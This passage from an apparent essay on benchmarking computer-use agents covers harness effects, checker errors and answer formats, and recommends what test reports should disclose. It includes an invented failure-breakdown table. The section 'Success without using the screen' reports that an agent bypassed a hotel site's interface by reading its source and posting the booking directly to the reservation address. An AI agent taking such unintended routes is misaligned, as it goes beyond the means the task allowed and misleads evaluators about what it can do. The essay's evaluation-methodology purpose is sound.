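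Removing images has no consistent effect in this comparison either. OpenHands provides only text from the page code. Gemini scored 25 points lower with OpenHands than with OpenManus, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly higher. OpenHands and OpenManus also use different prompts and action commands, so the change in input alone can't explain these results.

The match between model and harness can matter as much as the model. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of WeaveBench's desktop tasks with Anthropic's Claude Code and 13.2% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 did better with Codex CLI, passing 35.1%, than with Claude Code, where it passed 14.9%. Tests of WebFovea and KNOWS showed that the harness can also have a large effect on web tasks.

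Differences between harnesses aren't always large. On coding and terminal tasks, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that eight of twelve differences between two harnesses on the same model were within 5 points. It recommends comparing such differences with the variation between identical reruns. Emelyanov and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small gaps in their results may be due to chance.

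A harness limit can also look like a weakness of vision. When Li and colleagues restricted agents to the graphical interface, none passed more than 1.8% of tasks. They attribute this to screenshots filling the model's memory before the task ended. If so, the low scores are weak evidence of how well the model understood any one screen. They also conclude that the interface is the main constraint, on the grounds that the two domains that use it most, 3D work and design, had the lowest scores for every model with a meaningful pass rate. Their own results don't support this, since GPT-5.5 did better in design (40.0%) than in any other domain.

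Answer formats cause similar confusion. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a manual check of 20 test environments, 6 of which had a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format. Some tests required particular spacing or a field order that the instructions never mentioned. An agent could read the right date from the order page and still fail for writing "09/03" instead of "9 March". If a later version of the test accepted both, the agent's score would rise even if it read the page no better.

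The harness may produce the answer instead of the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that this happened in almost half of the runs in one part of a benchmark, for example after an error from the model provider. It recommends reporting such runs separately from the agent's mistakes.

### Success without using the screen

An agent can also complete a task by bypassing the interface. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, when asked to book a hotel suite on OSWorld 2.0, read the website's source code, found the address to which the site sends reservations and submitted the booking there. Steelman Labs is developing a rival kind of agent, so it has an interest in such examples, but other evidence supports the point. Across the five models that *OSWorld 2.0* analysed, terminal commands made up 24.7% of actions, almost as many as clicks (27.4%).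 Li and colleagues found that on the older OSWorld, an agent using only text commands performed as well as a screenshot-based agent running the same model, and needed about half the steps.

A booking may be equally good for the user however the agent makes it, but the result is a misleading measure of screen understanding. On the order page, an agent could request the order data directly, compare the dates in code and send the cancellation without finding an icon. We would learn that it can solve the problem, but nothing about its layout tagging. If the site then blocked direct requests, the score might collapse, and it could look as if the agent had suddenly lost its ability to read the screen.

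The tools an agent can use therefore affect what its score means. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent shell commands on OSWorld 2.0, where the main official baselines typically use only the graphical interface, so a higher score may not reflect better use of the screen. WebStep avoids most of this problem by prohibiting direct URL navigation and outside searches.

Matched tests can measure how an agent's results differ between using the screen and using text commands. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) has 440 tasks, each with the same goal, starting state and final check for both interfaces. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) made a similar comparison in four competitions and found that the same model's scores with a graphical interface and with direct commands were within four points of each other. The model scored higher with the graphical interface in two of the four.

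Strong agents don't always avoid the graphical interface. *RecreationWorld* (2026) lets agents combine it with another method, and the highest-scoring of the four models tested, GPT-6 Astra, also used the interface most. Observing or operating the screen took up 72.9% of its calls. With only four models, this doesn't show that using the screen caused the higher score.

### What a test report should state

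*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a score is a joint result of the model and its harness, although published figures often name only the model. To tell gaps in layout, meaning and problem solving apart, a reader needs more than the harness's name:

- **Input:** the exact images and page code that the model received, and how the harness converted its clicks. The audit by Dong and colleagues shows why the images matter. Without screenshots, the two model judges found only 8 and 6 of the wrongly rejected successes they had found with them (14 and 10).
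- **Pages:** the number, size and spacing of the elements, so that the reader can judge whether the results apply to dense screens.
- **Permitted routes:** whether the agent could use code, direct requests or web addresses, and how many of its successes depended on them.
- **Scoring:** how the checker decides, which answer formats it accepts, and how often it was wrong in a hand-checked sample of both passes and failures.
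- **Endings:** how often the agent declared success, how often the checker confirmed it, and how many runs the harness ended.
- **Causes:** the rule for finding the first decisive error, the evidence for each label, and how often independent judges agreed.
- **Separate tests:** results for each ability on the same screens, from matched questions or supplied answers.
- **Repeats:** how much the results changed when nothing in the test did.

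For an invented test in which an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks on pages like the order page, the breakdown might look like this:

| First decisive cause | Failures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict or broken task | 4 | The site's records show the right order cancelled, or no agent could have cancelled it |
| Harness | 2 | The model gave the right coordinates, but the click landed elsewhere |
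| Layout tagging | 12 | The agent chose the right order but clicked in another row |
| Semantic interpretation | 9 | The agent found the right row but took the archive icon for the cancel icon, or misread a legible date |
| Practical problem solving | 8 | The agent noted every date and status correctly but chose the wrong order |
| Unclear | 5 | The trajectory fits more than one cause |

Layout appears to cause the most failures here, but if all five unclear failures were errors of interpretation, interpretation would account for 14, more than layout. The report should therefore list the unclear cases separately instead of dividing them among the other causes.
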